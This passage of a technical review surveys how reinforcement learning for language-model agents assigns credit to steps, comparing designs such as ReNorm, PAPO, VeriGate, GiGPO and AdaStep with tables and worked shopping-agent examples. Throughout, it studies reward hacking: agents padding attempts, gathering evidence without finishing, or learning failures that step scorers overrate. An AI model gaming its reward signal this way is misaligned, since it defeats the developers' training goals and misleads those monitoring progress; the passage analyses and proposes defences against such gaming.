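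No agent study appears to have let a policy exploit a step scorer, retrained the scorer, and measured exploitation again under the same conditions. Choudhury's rounds come closest, but each round also reset the penalty that kept the policy near its starting point, so some of the renewed improvement may have come from the policy being free to change further.

Developers can also stop using the scorer before the policy learns to exploit it. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with a judge that rewarded inspection and reflection. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. Late in training, the agent kept gathering evidence and hit the limit before delivering a result in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% under outcome rewards alone. Without changing the judge, the researchers reduced its weight to zero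 between updates 20 and 30. This reduced the hacking, and the agent still reasoned at greater length and reflected more often than with a constant weight.

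## Can outcome checks keep step scores in line?

The most common remedy for a faulty step scorer is to use a check of the final result to limit the effect of its scores. PURE trained more stably when 10% of its problems had verified answers, and iStar lost almost eight points on WebShop when it merged step rewards into the outcome reward. So both the check and the method of combining it with step scores matter.

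### Four designs on one group of attempts

Suppose the shopping agent tries to buy the sneaker four times, and a scorer rates every step. Attempt C reads several product descriptions carefully and then buys the wrong colour. It fails, but its step scores have the highest total. Four designs turn these numbers into credit:

- *Adding:* add the total step score to the outcome, then compute GRPO's advantage from the sum.
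- *Centring:* compute GRPO's advantage from the outcomes, then add each attempt's step score minus the average for attempts with the same outcome.
- *Gating:* use the step scores only if all outcomes in the group agree.
- *Ranking failures:* compute GRPO's advantage from the outcomes, standardise the step scores among the failures, and add half of the result to each failure.

| Attempt | Outcome | Total step score | Adding | Centring | Gating | Ranking failures |
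|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good search, right shoe | 1 | 2.0 | +0.56 | +1.4 | +1 | +1 |
| B: vague search, right shoe by luck | 1 | 1.2 | −0.33 | +0.6 | +1 | +1 |
| C: careful reading, wrong colour | 0 | 3.6 | +1.22 | +0.2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| D: first result, wrong shoe | 0 | 1.2 | −1.44 | −2.2 | −1 | −1.5 |

Adding gives the most credit to a failure and discourages one of the two successes. Centring removes the average bonus for failures, but C stays positive because it scores 1.2 above the failures' average and the penalty for failing is only 1. Gating ignores the step scores here because the outcomes differ. If all four attempts had failed with these step scores, gating would use only those scores, and C would get +1.63. Ranking keeps both failures negative but gives them different values.

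Adding step scores to the outcome reward does less harm when they are too small to outweigh a success. In *Step-GRPO* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues trained policies on mathematics with rewards for format, a right answer and a PRM's score, combined in the ratio 1:4:3. Their formula takes weighted averages of the step scores and divides by $\ln(n+e)$ for a solution of $n$ steps, so the PRM's score cannot exceed 0.76. If the ratio gives the weights, the PRM adds at most 2.3, while a right answer adds 4. Their better policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 36.7% of the AIME 2024 problems, up from 28.7% before this training, and its solutions became less than a quarter as long.

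### Search agents with shifted step rewards

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, trained agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In their method, Principle Process Reward (PPR), a language model with 8 billion parameters scores each step. It picks the relevant criteria from a fixed list, such as correctness and format, and awards a share of the available points, $\hat r_t$, between 0 and 1. A rule called ReNorm then combines this score with the outcome $r_o$, which is 1 for an exact match with the known answer and 0 otherwise:

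$$r_t=\hat r_t+r_o-1$$

Under ReNorm, a step with a score of 0.9 earns 0.9 in a successful attempt and −0.1 in a failed one. Xu and colleagues derive this rule by subtracting each signal's average, but they assume that both averages are ½ instead of measuring them. ReNorm therefore adds the step score and the outcome, then shifts the sum by a constant. It does not centre scores within successes or failures.

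The shift removes the reward for padding a failed attempt, since each extra step lowers the total unless its score is perfect. In a successful attempt, extra steps still earn their full scores, so the five pointless trips to the product description mentioned earlier would add 8.75 to the shopping agent's reward. Padding did not become the norm in these experiments. The smaller agent settled on one search per question, but one search was usually enough for the questions it trained on.

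Xu and colleagues also say that the rule gives failed attempts no positive credit. This is true of the rewards, but they train with PPO, which can still give a failed attempt a positive advantage. For example, if the critic predicts a return of −0.5 and the actual return is −0.1, the advantage is positive.

They compared several ways of combining the rewards, using a 3-billion-parameter agent and three question-answering tests:

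| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ReNorm | 49.1 |
| Step scores added to the final reward | 44.6 |
| Step scores rescaled to the size of the outcome reward | 43.6 |
| Raw step scores | 38.4 |
| ReNorm, scorer without the list of criteria | 35.5 |

Removing the criteria hurt more than removing ReNorm, so the quality of the scorer still mattered under the outcome rule. Over seven tests, the full method averaged 37.5%, compared with 32.7% for an agent trained on outcomes alone. The gap was smaller with 7-billion-parameter agents, where the full method scored 40.0% and the best outcome-only method scored 38.1%. The outcome-only run in the paper's training curves was also unstable, so step scores cannot explain all the instability that PPR avoided.

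### Centring among failures or among successes

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, centre scores only among failures. They work on single written solutions in mathematics. A frozen PRM scores the steps, and the method averages these scores in short windows, with a deduction for abrupt changes, to get one score $S_i$ per solution. If $\mu_{\text{fail}}$ is the failures' average score in the group, the advantage is

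$$A_i=A_i^{\text{out}}+\lambda\times\begin{cases}S_i & \text{if the answer is right}\\ S_i-\mu_{\text{fail}} & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

In one example from Rezaei Ravari and colleagues, the policy had to maximise an expression in four variables. Its solution assumed that all four were equal and got ¾, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The argument was tidy, and the PRM gave it 0.736. The group's other wrong solutions were tidy too. The average score for wrong solutions was 0.643, and centring subtracted this average, which cut the bonus to 0.093. The researchers also tried centring the scores of correct solutions, but accuracy fell in preliminary tests. They attribute this to a smaller gap between right and wrong solutions.

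They describe centring as a way to reduce variance without changing the average gradient. This would be true if the gradients of failures averaged zero, but only the gradients of all outputs together do. In the earlier example with two buttons, blue succeeds and has a gradient of +½, while black is the only failure, so the average gradient over failures is −½. Subtracting a positive number from the failures' scores therefore pushes the policy away from black and toward success.

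Centring in effect raises the reward for a right answer. Failures scored about 0.56 on average in the paper's data, so the increase is roughly $0.56\lambda$. This may be why the method works. A run with a larger outcome reward and no centring would test this, but the paper's comparisons do not include one.

The main experiments used a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and eight attempts per problem.

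| Training | MATH-500 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 68.4 | 31.3 |
| Process scores without centring | 67.8 | 30.8 |
| Process scores centred among failures | 74.9 | 35.1 |

Without centring, the PRM brought no benefit on these two tests. With four attempts per problem, subtracting one average from the whole group gave 63.8% on MATH-500, compared with 74.1% for centring among failures. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the centred scores gave the best accuracy on MATH-500, at 81.5% against 77.3%, but an outcome-only run did better on the small AMC 2023 test, at 66.0% against 57.0%.

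*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), also on mathematics, does the reverse and compares process scores only among successes. As a policy improves, more groups contain only right answers, and these groups provide no training signal for GRPO. In the paper's outcome-only training, the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. PAPO uses a language model with access to a reference solution to score each solution's reasoning 0, ½ or 1. It standardises these scores among the right answers and adds the result to the outcome advantage. Wrong answers get no process credit. In the shopping example, A would get +2, B would get 0, and both failures would stay at −1.

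A 7-billion-parameter policy trained only on the judge's score reached 44.0% on OlympiadBench in the first 300 updates. Its solutions then grew longer, and after update 600 its accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 updates. Multiplying the judge's score by the outcome prevented this collapse, but accuracy reached only 46.7%, compared with 46.3% for outcomes alone. Accuracy reached 51.3% when the score and the outcome were standardised separately.

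This design protects against rewarding well-written wrong answers, but it can penalise right ones. If seven of eight attempts succeed, each success has an outcome advantage of 0.38. A right answer whose process score is one standard deviation below the successes' average then has a total advantage of −0.62. When every attempt succeeds, the judge's scores alone determine which right answers are discouraged.

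### Step scores only after a complete failure

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses plain GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and a PRM only when all the answers are wrong. This gate is narrower than the one in the shopping example because groups with only right answers get no process credit. Complete failure is common on hard problems. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. With the paper's 1.5-billion-parameter policy, 45.6% of the MATH training problems initially had no right answer in the group.

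For these groups, the credit for step $j$ of solution $i$ starts from the sum of its own score and all later scores, which the method then standardises over all steps in the group:

$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k\ge j}r_{i,k},\qquad A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

Agrawal and colleagues prove that these advantages stay the same if every $c_{i,j}$ in the group shifts by the same amount or grows by the same factor, so a trick that raises all of them equally has no effect. Padding a solution does change the advantages, because it raises the sums only in that solution. Suppose two wrong solutions have two and six steps, and every step scores 0.5. The first step of the longer solution gets an advantage of +1.73, while both steps of the shorter one get negative advantages.

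The comparisons separate the effect of the gate from the effect of the method of assigning credit. The whole-solution score in the table is the product of the PRM's step scores.

| Training of the 1.5B policy | MATH-500 (%) | GSM8K (%) | AMC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 39.8 | 71.1 | 15.1 |
| Whole-solution score, no gate | 14.2 | 31.2 | 3.6 |
| Whole-solution score, with the gate | 39.6 | 71.0 | 25.3 |
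| Step credit, no gate | 34.0 | 67.7 | 7.2 |
| Step credit, with the gate (VeriGate) | 41.6 | 72.1 | 27.7 |

The gate accounts for most of the difference, since even the crude whole-solution score came close to the full method once the gate was in place. The paper reports that relative gains over outcome-only training, averaged across six tests, were about 20% for this policy and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. In percentage points, average accuracy rose by about 3.0 and 1.6. Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO that uses no process scores, scored 44.4% on MATH-500, higher than VeriGate.

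Agrawal and colleagues also trained the smaller policy on 2,969 hard problems that it had failed completely after a first round of training, so nearly all the credit came from the PRM. The policy still solved almost none of those problems. But it scored 35.0% on MATH-500, compared with 20.0% for outcome-only training on the same problems, so learning from failures helped with easier problems.

### Ranking failures in a tool-using agent

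For an agent, a near miss can contain most of the right actions. The Agents-A1 Team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (2026), in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters*, used this idea to train a tool-calling agent with 35 billion parameters. A language model checks which items on a task's checklist an attempt satisfied, and the process score is the share satisfied. The advantage is

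$$A_i=A_i^{\text{out}}+0.5\times\mathbf{1}[\text{attempt } i \text{ failed}]\times A_i^{\text{proc}}$$

where the method standardises $A_i^{\text{proc}}$ among failures only. A failure that satisfies eight of ten items therefore loses less than one that satisfies three. The team argues that successful attempts already satisfy every item, so scoring them again would count the same thing twice. It cites *PAPO* for its asymmetric design, although *PAPO* scores the successes and leaves out the failures.

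The ranking can still give failures positive credit. With one success in eight attempts, the outcome advantage of a failure is only −0.38, so any failure whose checklist score is more than 0.76 standard deviations above the failures' average gets positive credit. When all eight attempts fail, the outcome term is zero and credit depends only on the checklist.

The results provide little evidence about this design. The team's score on τ²-Bench rose from 32.5% to 82.5%, but that gain includes the effect of training on example conversations, and no comparison isolates the effect of ranking failures. The starting model's official score was 81.2%, far above the 32.5% the team measured. The team suggests that differences in benchmark versions and test environments may explain the gap. The reinforcement learning lasted only a few updates and used 64 tasks, chosen because the agent had nearly solved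 them.

### Penalties for faults that a program can verify

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, avoid learned step scorers. They argue that a program can often recognise a bad move, such as phoning a customer outside business hours or deleting a database, more reliably than it can recognise progress. Their method subtracts a fixed penalty at the offending action. Positive reward comes mainly from the outcome, but the method also gives a small credit when the agent meets an obligation, such as making a required check before acting.

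Such rules mostly concern behaviour that does not determine whether the task succeeds, so an outcome reward cannot teach them and may even favour shortcuts that break them. The penalties also create reward differences for GRPO to learn from when all attempts fail, provided some break the rules and others do not.

On TerminalBench, where agents type commands on a real computer system, Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter agent five times with each reward.

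| Measure per attempt | Outcome only | Outcome and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved (%) | 12.2 | 9.7 |
| Harmful actions | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions | about 4 | about 13 |

The difference in tasks solved is within the variation between runs. The agent did not avoid harm simply by doing less, but it solved too few tasks for the experiment to show whether a capable agent would keep its success rate.

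A penalty without an outcome reward can teach an agent to do nothing, which Li and Shi call the *inaction trap*. When they penalised failed proof steps in theorem proving and gave no other reward, success fell to almost zero in all three runs. They therefore advise developers to penalise specific actions rather than a lack of progress, to keep the outcome reward as the main incentive, and to pair each penalty with credit for the correct action. That credit only applies if the agent sometimes takes the correct action during training, so they added a few demonstrations to make sure it did.

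Li and Shi object to learned judges partly because of a customer-service experiment in which a rule and a judge scored the same behaviour. The judge, a copy of the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, caught every violation, but about 6% of the violations it flagged were false. Agents trained with the rule committed 0.38 violations per attempt and solved 33% of tasks, while agents trained with the judge committed 0.94 and solved none. A frozen judge did no better, so Li and Shi blame the false alarms rather than changes in the judge during training.

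The result is less decisive than the paper suggests. The rule's success rate was 0.33 ± 0.47 over three runs, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would produce. The judge was also very small. In another test, on airline customer service, a 4-billion-parameter judge predicted failures much better than the rules did, but training on its verdicts reduced success to zero, while training on outcome rewards raised it to about 50%.

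On the same airline tasks, general verifiable rules, such as confirming before acting, led the agent to stop making the necessary calls. Rules taken from the airline's policy avoided this but did no better than outcome rewards alone. They could rule out forbidden changes to a booking but not identify which permitted change the customer wanted.

### Errors that outcome checks cannot stop

All the designs that use outcomes to limit step scores need a reliable way to separate success from failure. Such a check may not exist for a research report or an open-ended conversation. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues suggest using feedback from tools, consistency tests or a learned evaluator instead. But a policy that exploits errors in a learned evaluator also gets past the limit on step scores.

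Even a fairly accurate check can accept many false successes when real ones are rare. Suppose an agent solves 1% of its tasks and the check wrongly accepts 5% of failures. In 100 attempts, the check would accept about one correct result and five wrong ones. Every design would treat all six as successes, and *PAPO* would also rank them by style. A check can also reject correct answers. The outcome reward for Xu and colleagues' search agents requires an exact match, so if an agent gives the right answer in different words, ReNorm turns every step reward in that attempt into a penalty or zero.

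An agent can learn to fail in ways that earn high step scores even when the outcome check is correct. When every attempt at a task fails, the shopping agent may learn to imitate attempt C, in which it read carefully but bought the wrong item. The outcome check corrects this only if some attempts start to succeed.

Li and Shi report a mild case from software repair. They rewarded an 8-billion-parameter agent for running tests and making edits, and penalised it for repeating failed commands. Productive actions rose from about 1.5 per attempt to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, and penalised actions became rarer. A developer who watched only the process reward would have seen steady progress, but the agent still solved essentially no bugs. Its habits did look more like a good engineer's, and they might help a stronger model.

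Training length also limits what these experiments can establish. The long runs were all on written mathematics, with 3,300 updates in *Step-GRPO*, about 1,090 in *PAPO*, and 800 to 900 in *VeriGate*. For search agents, Xu and colleagues' comparison of stability mainly covers the first 300 updates, and Li and Shi's airline runs lasted only 20. Tan and colleagues trained a policy on the judge's score alone that looked healthy for the first 300 updates but collapsed after update 600, so a 300-update test would have missed the collapse.

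## What decides whether a finer signal raises or lowers variance?

Training with finer credit collapsed early in CM2, but assigning credit per step worked better than per trajectory in iStar, and per token worked better than per step in SAO. These results are compatible if the effect of finer credit varies by task. Several papers from 2026 suggest that it depends on how much of the variation in later reward the action itself explains. A shopping agent's choice of shoe colour largely decides whether the purchase succeeds. But when the agent chooses between two similar searches, almost all the variation comes from what it does afterwards, so the later reward reveals little about the search.

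### Comparing actions taken in the same state

GiGPO assigns credit to steps without a PRM or a critic. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, start from the fact that several attempts at one task often pass through exactly the same state, such as the same page of search results. Their software collects these moments and compares what followed each action. A step's return $R_t$ is the reward from that step onward, discounted for every step of delay, and the step's total advantage is

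$$A_t=A^E+\omega\,\frac{R_t-\bar R(s_t)}{F}$$

Here $A^E$ is GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt, $\bar R(s_t)$ is the average return from the same state, and $F$ is either the standard deviation of those returns or 1. Feng and colleagues set $\omega$ to 1.

In an example based on theirs, an agent opens the second item on a results page, finds it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. Another attempt clicks "Next Page" from the same results and fails. With a reward of 1 and a discount of 5% per step, the three choices made from the results page have returns of 0.86, 0.95 and 0. The average is 0.60, so the step advantages are +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60 before any scaling. The ranking is right, but opening the wrong item still gets positive credit because that attempt eventually succeeded.

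Over three runs each, GiGPO raised success on WebShop from GRPO's 56.8% to 67.4% with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and from 66.1% to 75.2% with a 7-billion-parameter policy. In the household game ALFWorld, success rose from 72.8% to 86.7% and from 77.6% to 90.8%, respectively. Removing either half of the advantage clearly hurt performance. The extra calculation took about half a second of a six-minute update.

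GiGPO needs states that repeat. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the states in a group of attempts repeated. If none repeat, the step advantage is zero and only GRPO's advantage remains. An agent that writes its own search queries or code seldom sees exactly the same text twice, which may be why GiGPO did slightly worse than GRPO on the search tasks of Tao and colleagues.

### The same correct click with opposite credit

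Even when states repeat, a single return is a noisy measure of how good an action was. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WebShop in which the agent has to buy a three-pack of meat snacks in the "three meat" flavour. In two attempts, the agent reached the same product page and correctly clicked "three meat". In one, it then chose the pack size and bought the snacks, finishing in 8 steps. In the other, it chose the right size but went back to browse more pages, and succeeded only after 23 steps. GiGPO gave the click an advantage of +3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one.

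Discounting explains the whole gap. A success earned 10 points in these runs, and each step of delay reduced that reward by 5%. If the click came at step 6 in both attempts, its returns were $10\times0.95^2=9.03$ and $10\times0.95^{17}=4.18$. They differ by 4.84, which is the gap between −1.51 and +3.33. The click was equally good both times, and the returns differed because of what the agent did later.

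AdaStep keeps GiGPO's comparison but multiplies the step advantage by a weight $w$ that it calculates separately for each state. Let $Q(a)$ be the average return after action $a$ and $V$ the average over all the policy's actions in that state. The true step advantage is $A^*=Q(a)-V$. With a large group, GiGPO's unscaled estimate is

$$A=R-V=A^*+\eta,\qquad \eta=R-Q(a)$$

The noise $\eta$ averages zero for every action. Wang, Wu and colleagues choose the weight that minimises the average squared error:

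$$\mathbb{E}\big[(wA-A^*)^2\big]=w^2\,\mathbb{E}[A^2]-2w\,\mathbb{E}[AA^*]+\mathbb{E}[A^{*2}]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w=\mathbb{E}[AA^*]/\mathbb{E}[A^2]$. Because the noise averages zero for each action, the numerator is just the variance of $Q$ across actions. The denominator is the total variance of the return, so

$$w=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(a)]+\mathbb{E}_a[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid a)]}$$

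This ratio is signal divided by signal plus noise, which equals the share of the variation in return that the action explains. Small groups shrink the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so they don't change the ratio.

The table shows this calculation for two states in the web store. The policy picks each of two actions half the time, a success counts as 1, and there is no discount.

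| Choice | Chance of success after each action | Signal | Noise | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong colour, just before buying | 95% and 0% | 0.226 | 0.024 | 0.90 |
| Two similar searches at the start | 55% and 45% | 0.0025 | 0.2475 | 0.01 |

AdaStep keeps almost all of the step credit for the colour but removes almost all of it for the search. In the meat-snack example, it changed the two advantages to 1.07 and 0.35, shrinking the gap between them from 4.84 to 0.72, which implies a weight of about 0.15. Both advantages are positive because both attempts succeeded and the outcome advantage, which AdaStep doesn't change, now outweighs the step advantage.

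A weight shrinks signal and noise together, so the credit in any one state is no more informative than before. It helps because all states update the same model parameters, and states with noisy comparisons now add less noise to the shared update. However, small real differences also disappear. The better search in the table has a true advantage of +0.05, but after weighting its step advantage averages only +0.0005, and more data doesn't change that average. The agent then has to learn the better search from the outcome advantage.

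### How well the weighting works

Wang, Wu and colleagues trained three policies on ALFWorld, WebShop and eight easy tasks from ScienceWorld, a text world of simple science experiments. The table shows how many percentage points AdaStep added to GiGPO's success rate, averaged over three runs.

| Policy | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | +2.6 | +0.7 | +9.4 |
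| Qwen3, 4 billion | +5.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | +5.0 | +4.8 | +0.5 |

All nine differences favour AdaStep, though the smallest are well within the variation between runs. With the largest policy, AdaStep reached 97.7% success on ALFWorld and 82.4% on WebShop, and it beat every fixed weight tested. HGPO refines GiGPO's comparison by also accounting for how the agent reached a state. On ALFWorld with the 4-billion-parameter policy, HGPO came within 1.1 points of AdaStep, closer than GiGPO. On WebShop with the two smaller policies, HGPO did worse than GiGPO and trailed AdaStep by 21.9 and 3.8 points. AdaStep's leads over GRPO are harder to interpret. For the 7-billion-parameter policy on WebShop, GRPO's result matches the one in Feng and colleagues to the decimal, although they allowed 15 steps per purchase and the AdaStep runs allowed 30.

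A separate test on 3,666 groups of WebShop states checked whether weighting makes the credit more accurate. Half of the recorded returns were used to set the weights, and the other half to estimate each action's true advantage. Weighting cut the variation in credit for the same action by 64% and the squared error by 34%. Giving no step credit removes all the variation but leaves a larger error than weighting does, so the weights preserved some information about the actions.

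The derivation assumes that the pairs of action and return at a state are independent samples, but they often aren't. An agent that visits the results page three times contributes three samples that share one ending. In Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld run, each task had eight attempts, so any group of ten or more samples from one state must include repeated visits by the same attempt. Such groups made up more than 20% of the total early in training. Two agents on the same page may also have different histories. One may have already read the description or have only two steps left, and the formula can attribute the resulting difference in return to the action.

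Small groups can also inflate the estimated weight. If $N$ returns come from $K$ different actions and the actions make no difference, the true weight is zero, but the estimated weight averages $(K-1)/(N-1)$. With four actions seen twice each, that is 3/7, or about 0.43. The software therefore keeps a good deal of noise in groups where it has little data.

AdaStep calculates a weight only if a group contains at least two actions with at least two returns each. Other groups keep their full step advantage, even if every attempt took the same action and the formula would give zero. Full weight worked best for the groups without a calculated weight, with 97.6% on ALFWorld against 92.2% when they got no step credit. Many of these groups contain several actions seen once each, so they can carry a real signal that the formula cannot measure. Wang, Wu and colleagues don't report how many groups qualified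 for a calculated weight, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the formula.

### Averaging over what happens later

Training can replace a noisy return with an average instead of shrinking it. Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Definition*, merge all attempts at a task into a graph, with states as points and actions as the arrows between them. A state's value is the average result of everything that followed it in any attempt. A step's credit is the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current one. In the meat-snack example, both clicks have the same starting page and the same destination, so they would get the same credit.

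Yao, Fu and colleagues prove that this credit has a squared error no larger than GiGPO's or GRPO's if the environment is deterministic and the state values are exact, but values from eight attempts are not exact. For open-ended tasks, where states seldom repeat, their method can also merge states whose texts are similar enough by a numerical measure. A loose threshold could merge two product pages that differ only in the selected colour, and the agent would then get no credit for choosing the right colour.

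They also point out that simpler schemes, including step-level GRPO, mistakenly compare the second step of one attempt with the second step of another. By then the attempts are usually in different states, so the group's average is not a proper baseline for any of them, no matter how many attempts are in the group.

Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, build a similar graph but reward steps for shortening the path to a success. Early in ALFWorld training, about 22% of the steps in failed attempts brought the agent closer to the goal, and about 65% of the steps in successful attempts did not. Giving every step in an attempt the same outcome reward credits these steps wrongly.

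### Measurements of the gradient

All these results concern success rates or errors in credit. In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) measured the gradient itself, though in an artificial environment and with a small policy of about 30,000 parameters. In each trajectory, the policy chooses one of four doors four times, and the reward is the share of correct choices. Between choices it goes through up to 50 routine turns, in which it also picks a path, but every path leads to an equivalent future. They call the share of turns that affect the reward the *decision density*.

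At a routine turn, the action explains none of the variation in reward. Exact step credit is zero there, whereas a shared outcome still pushes on the routine choice and adds noise to the update. Pernot and Retault measured the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient, which is the size of the average update divided by its spread across batches:

| Share of turns that matter | Signal-to-noise ratio of step credit relative to shared credit | Updates to reach 90% reward, step credit | Updates to reach 90% reward, shared credit |
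|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.3 | about 77 | about 77 |
| 1 in 51 | 17.4 | 102 | 225 |

Between these extremes, the first ratio grew almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the density, as the theory predicts. If averaging over more attempts reduces noise in the usual way, a ratio of 17.4 means that shared credit needs about 300 times as many attempts for an equally precise update. The effect on learning was much smaller. Step credit halved the number of updates needed when decisions were rare and made no difference when every turn mattered. It also used far more computation, because the training runs estimated values by playing eight new continuations from every state visited.

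The gradient measurements used exact values, which no real agent has. With random errors in the values, the theory says that the advantage of step credit grows as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho+\sigma^2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the decision density and $\sigma^2$ measures the noise that the errors add to the gradient at each turn. Leaving out constant factors, a fall in density from 1 to 1/51 makes step credit 7.1 times as valuable if the errors are negligible. With $\sigma^2=0.5$, the same fall makes it only 1.7 times as valuable. Fine credit therefore pays off most when few decisions matter and the estimates are good enough to tell which ones.

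This could reconcile the earlier results. SAO's token-level critic received extra training and was less accurate without it, whereas in CM2 each wrong verdict by the judge counted in full toward a step's credit. But neither study measured how dense the decisions were or how noisy its scores were, so this explanation is still a hypothesis. No published study appears to have measured gradient variance at several granularities for a language-model agent.

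The closest comparison for such an agent changes only the weight on each unit. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines GRPO's and GiGPO's advantages as $(1-\lambda)A^E+\lambda A^S$, where $A^S$ is the step advantage. The adaptive version raises $\lambda$ at steps where the agent's output was improbable compared with the rest of its attempt. Such steps tend to offer a real choice. When the researchers resampled outputs from the same situations, two outputs led to different actions 17.9% of the time at the more surprising steps and 10.4% at the less surprising ones.

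| Credit in ALFWorld, policy with 1.5 billion parameters | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole attempt only | 85.9 |
| Step only | 84.6 |
| Half of each | 93.1 |
| Adaptive mix | 96.9 |
| Adaptive mix, weights shuffled among the steps of each attempt | 88.5 |

Coarse and fine credit performed about equally well when used alone, with a gap of 1.3 points, or fewer than two of the 128 test tasks. Any mixture did better than either. Shuffling the same weights among the steps lowered success by 8.3 points, or about 11 tasks, which supports the idea that the right granularity varies from step to step. However, the researchers trained each version only once and picked its best checkpoint by success on the same set of tasks. Surprise is also a rough guide, because an agent can hesitate between two actions that work equally well.

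### Errors that repeat

The AdaStep weight measures random error by how much the return varies after the same action. An error that occurs every time doesn't vary, so the formula counts it as signal. Suppose a developer replaces the store's reward with a learned scorer that overrates reopening the product description. Returns average 0.9 after reopening it and 0.6 after picking the right colour, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases. If the policy chooses each action half the time, the signal is $0.15^2=0.0225$ and the noise is 0.0025. With the resulting weight of 0.9, training teaches the agent to reopen descriptions. AdaStep's experiments avoided this problem because their returns came from the actual result of each task.

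The same limit applies to other measures of noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) treats a reward as a trajectory-dependent average plus random noise, so a scorer's consistent mistakes are part of the average. Pernot and Retault assume in their formula for noisy values that errors don't change the average gradient, and they warn that a consistent error can misdirect the update without lowering its signal-to-noise ratio. SAO partly relies on a critic's predictions, which reduces random error but adds consistent error, as *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) also notes.

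Shrinking noisy credit therefore does not prevent reward hacking, and neither do larger batches. To find a consistent error, developers need evidence from outside the scorer. Zhang describes one way to get it for agents, in which software restores the exact state before a step, tries the action and an alternative, and lets the same policy finish the task each time. The average difference in the real outcome between the two is an unbiased estimate of what the action contributed under that policy.

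Written records alone may not show which action is better. In Zhang's example, a hidden condition is on half the time, the agent's action always matches it, and the reward is always 1. The records would look the same whether one action was better than the other by ½ on average or worse by ½. An estimate of this difference from those records can therefore have a tiny variance and still have the wrong sign.

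### An experiment that changes only the unit of credit

A direct test could use the web store, where software can restore any page. One critic would predict the chance of success after every token, and the real outcome would replace its prediction at the end. The credit for a unit would be the change in predicted success from its start to its end:

| Unit | Credit shared by all tokens in the unit |
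|---|---|
| Trajectory | Real outcome minus the first prediction |
| Step | Prediction after the step minus prediction before it |
| Token | Prediction after the token minus prediction before it |

If the critic's predictions were exact, all three versions would have the same average gradient, and their updates would differ only in noise. With a real critic, the step and token versions could also point in a wrong direction on average. The trajectory version would avoid this because it uses the critic's first prediction only as a baseline, and a poor baseline doesn't change the average gradient. Its gradient, averaged over a very large number of attempts, would therefore give a reference direction for checking the other two. None of the versions should divide by a group's standard deviation, since that would rescale them differently.

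Researchers would first compute all three gradients on the same few hundred batches from one fixed policy. They would also restore a sample of pages, try several actions on each, and finish the task many times after each action to measure how much of the variation in outcome the action explains. If this share decides which gradient has lower variance, step credit should have a larger advantage on tasks where a few choices explain most of the variation, and lose it where the critic's errors are larger than the differences between actions. If the ranking of the units does not change with the share, the explanation is wrong.

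The second stage would train each version from the same starting policy, with the same learning rate and number of updates. Pernot and Retault used 32 random seeds for their gradient measurements and eight for training, which would be a reasonable minimum here too. Some runs would add known errors to the critic's predictions. Fresh random errors should make step and token updates noisier, and larger batches should offset that noise. A fixed bonus for every page with an open description should teach the agent to open descriptions, and larger batches should only make it learn this more reliably.
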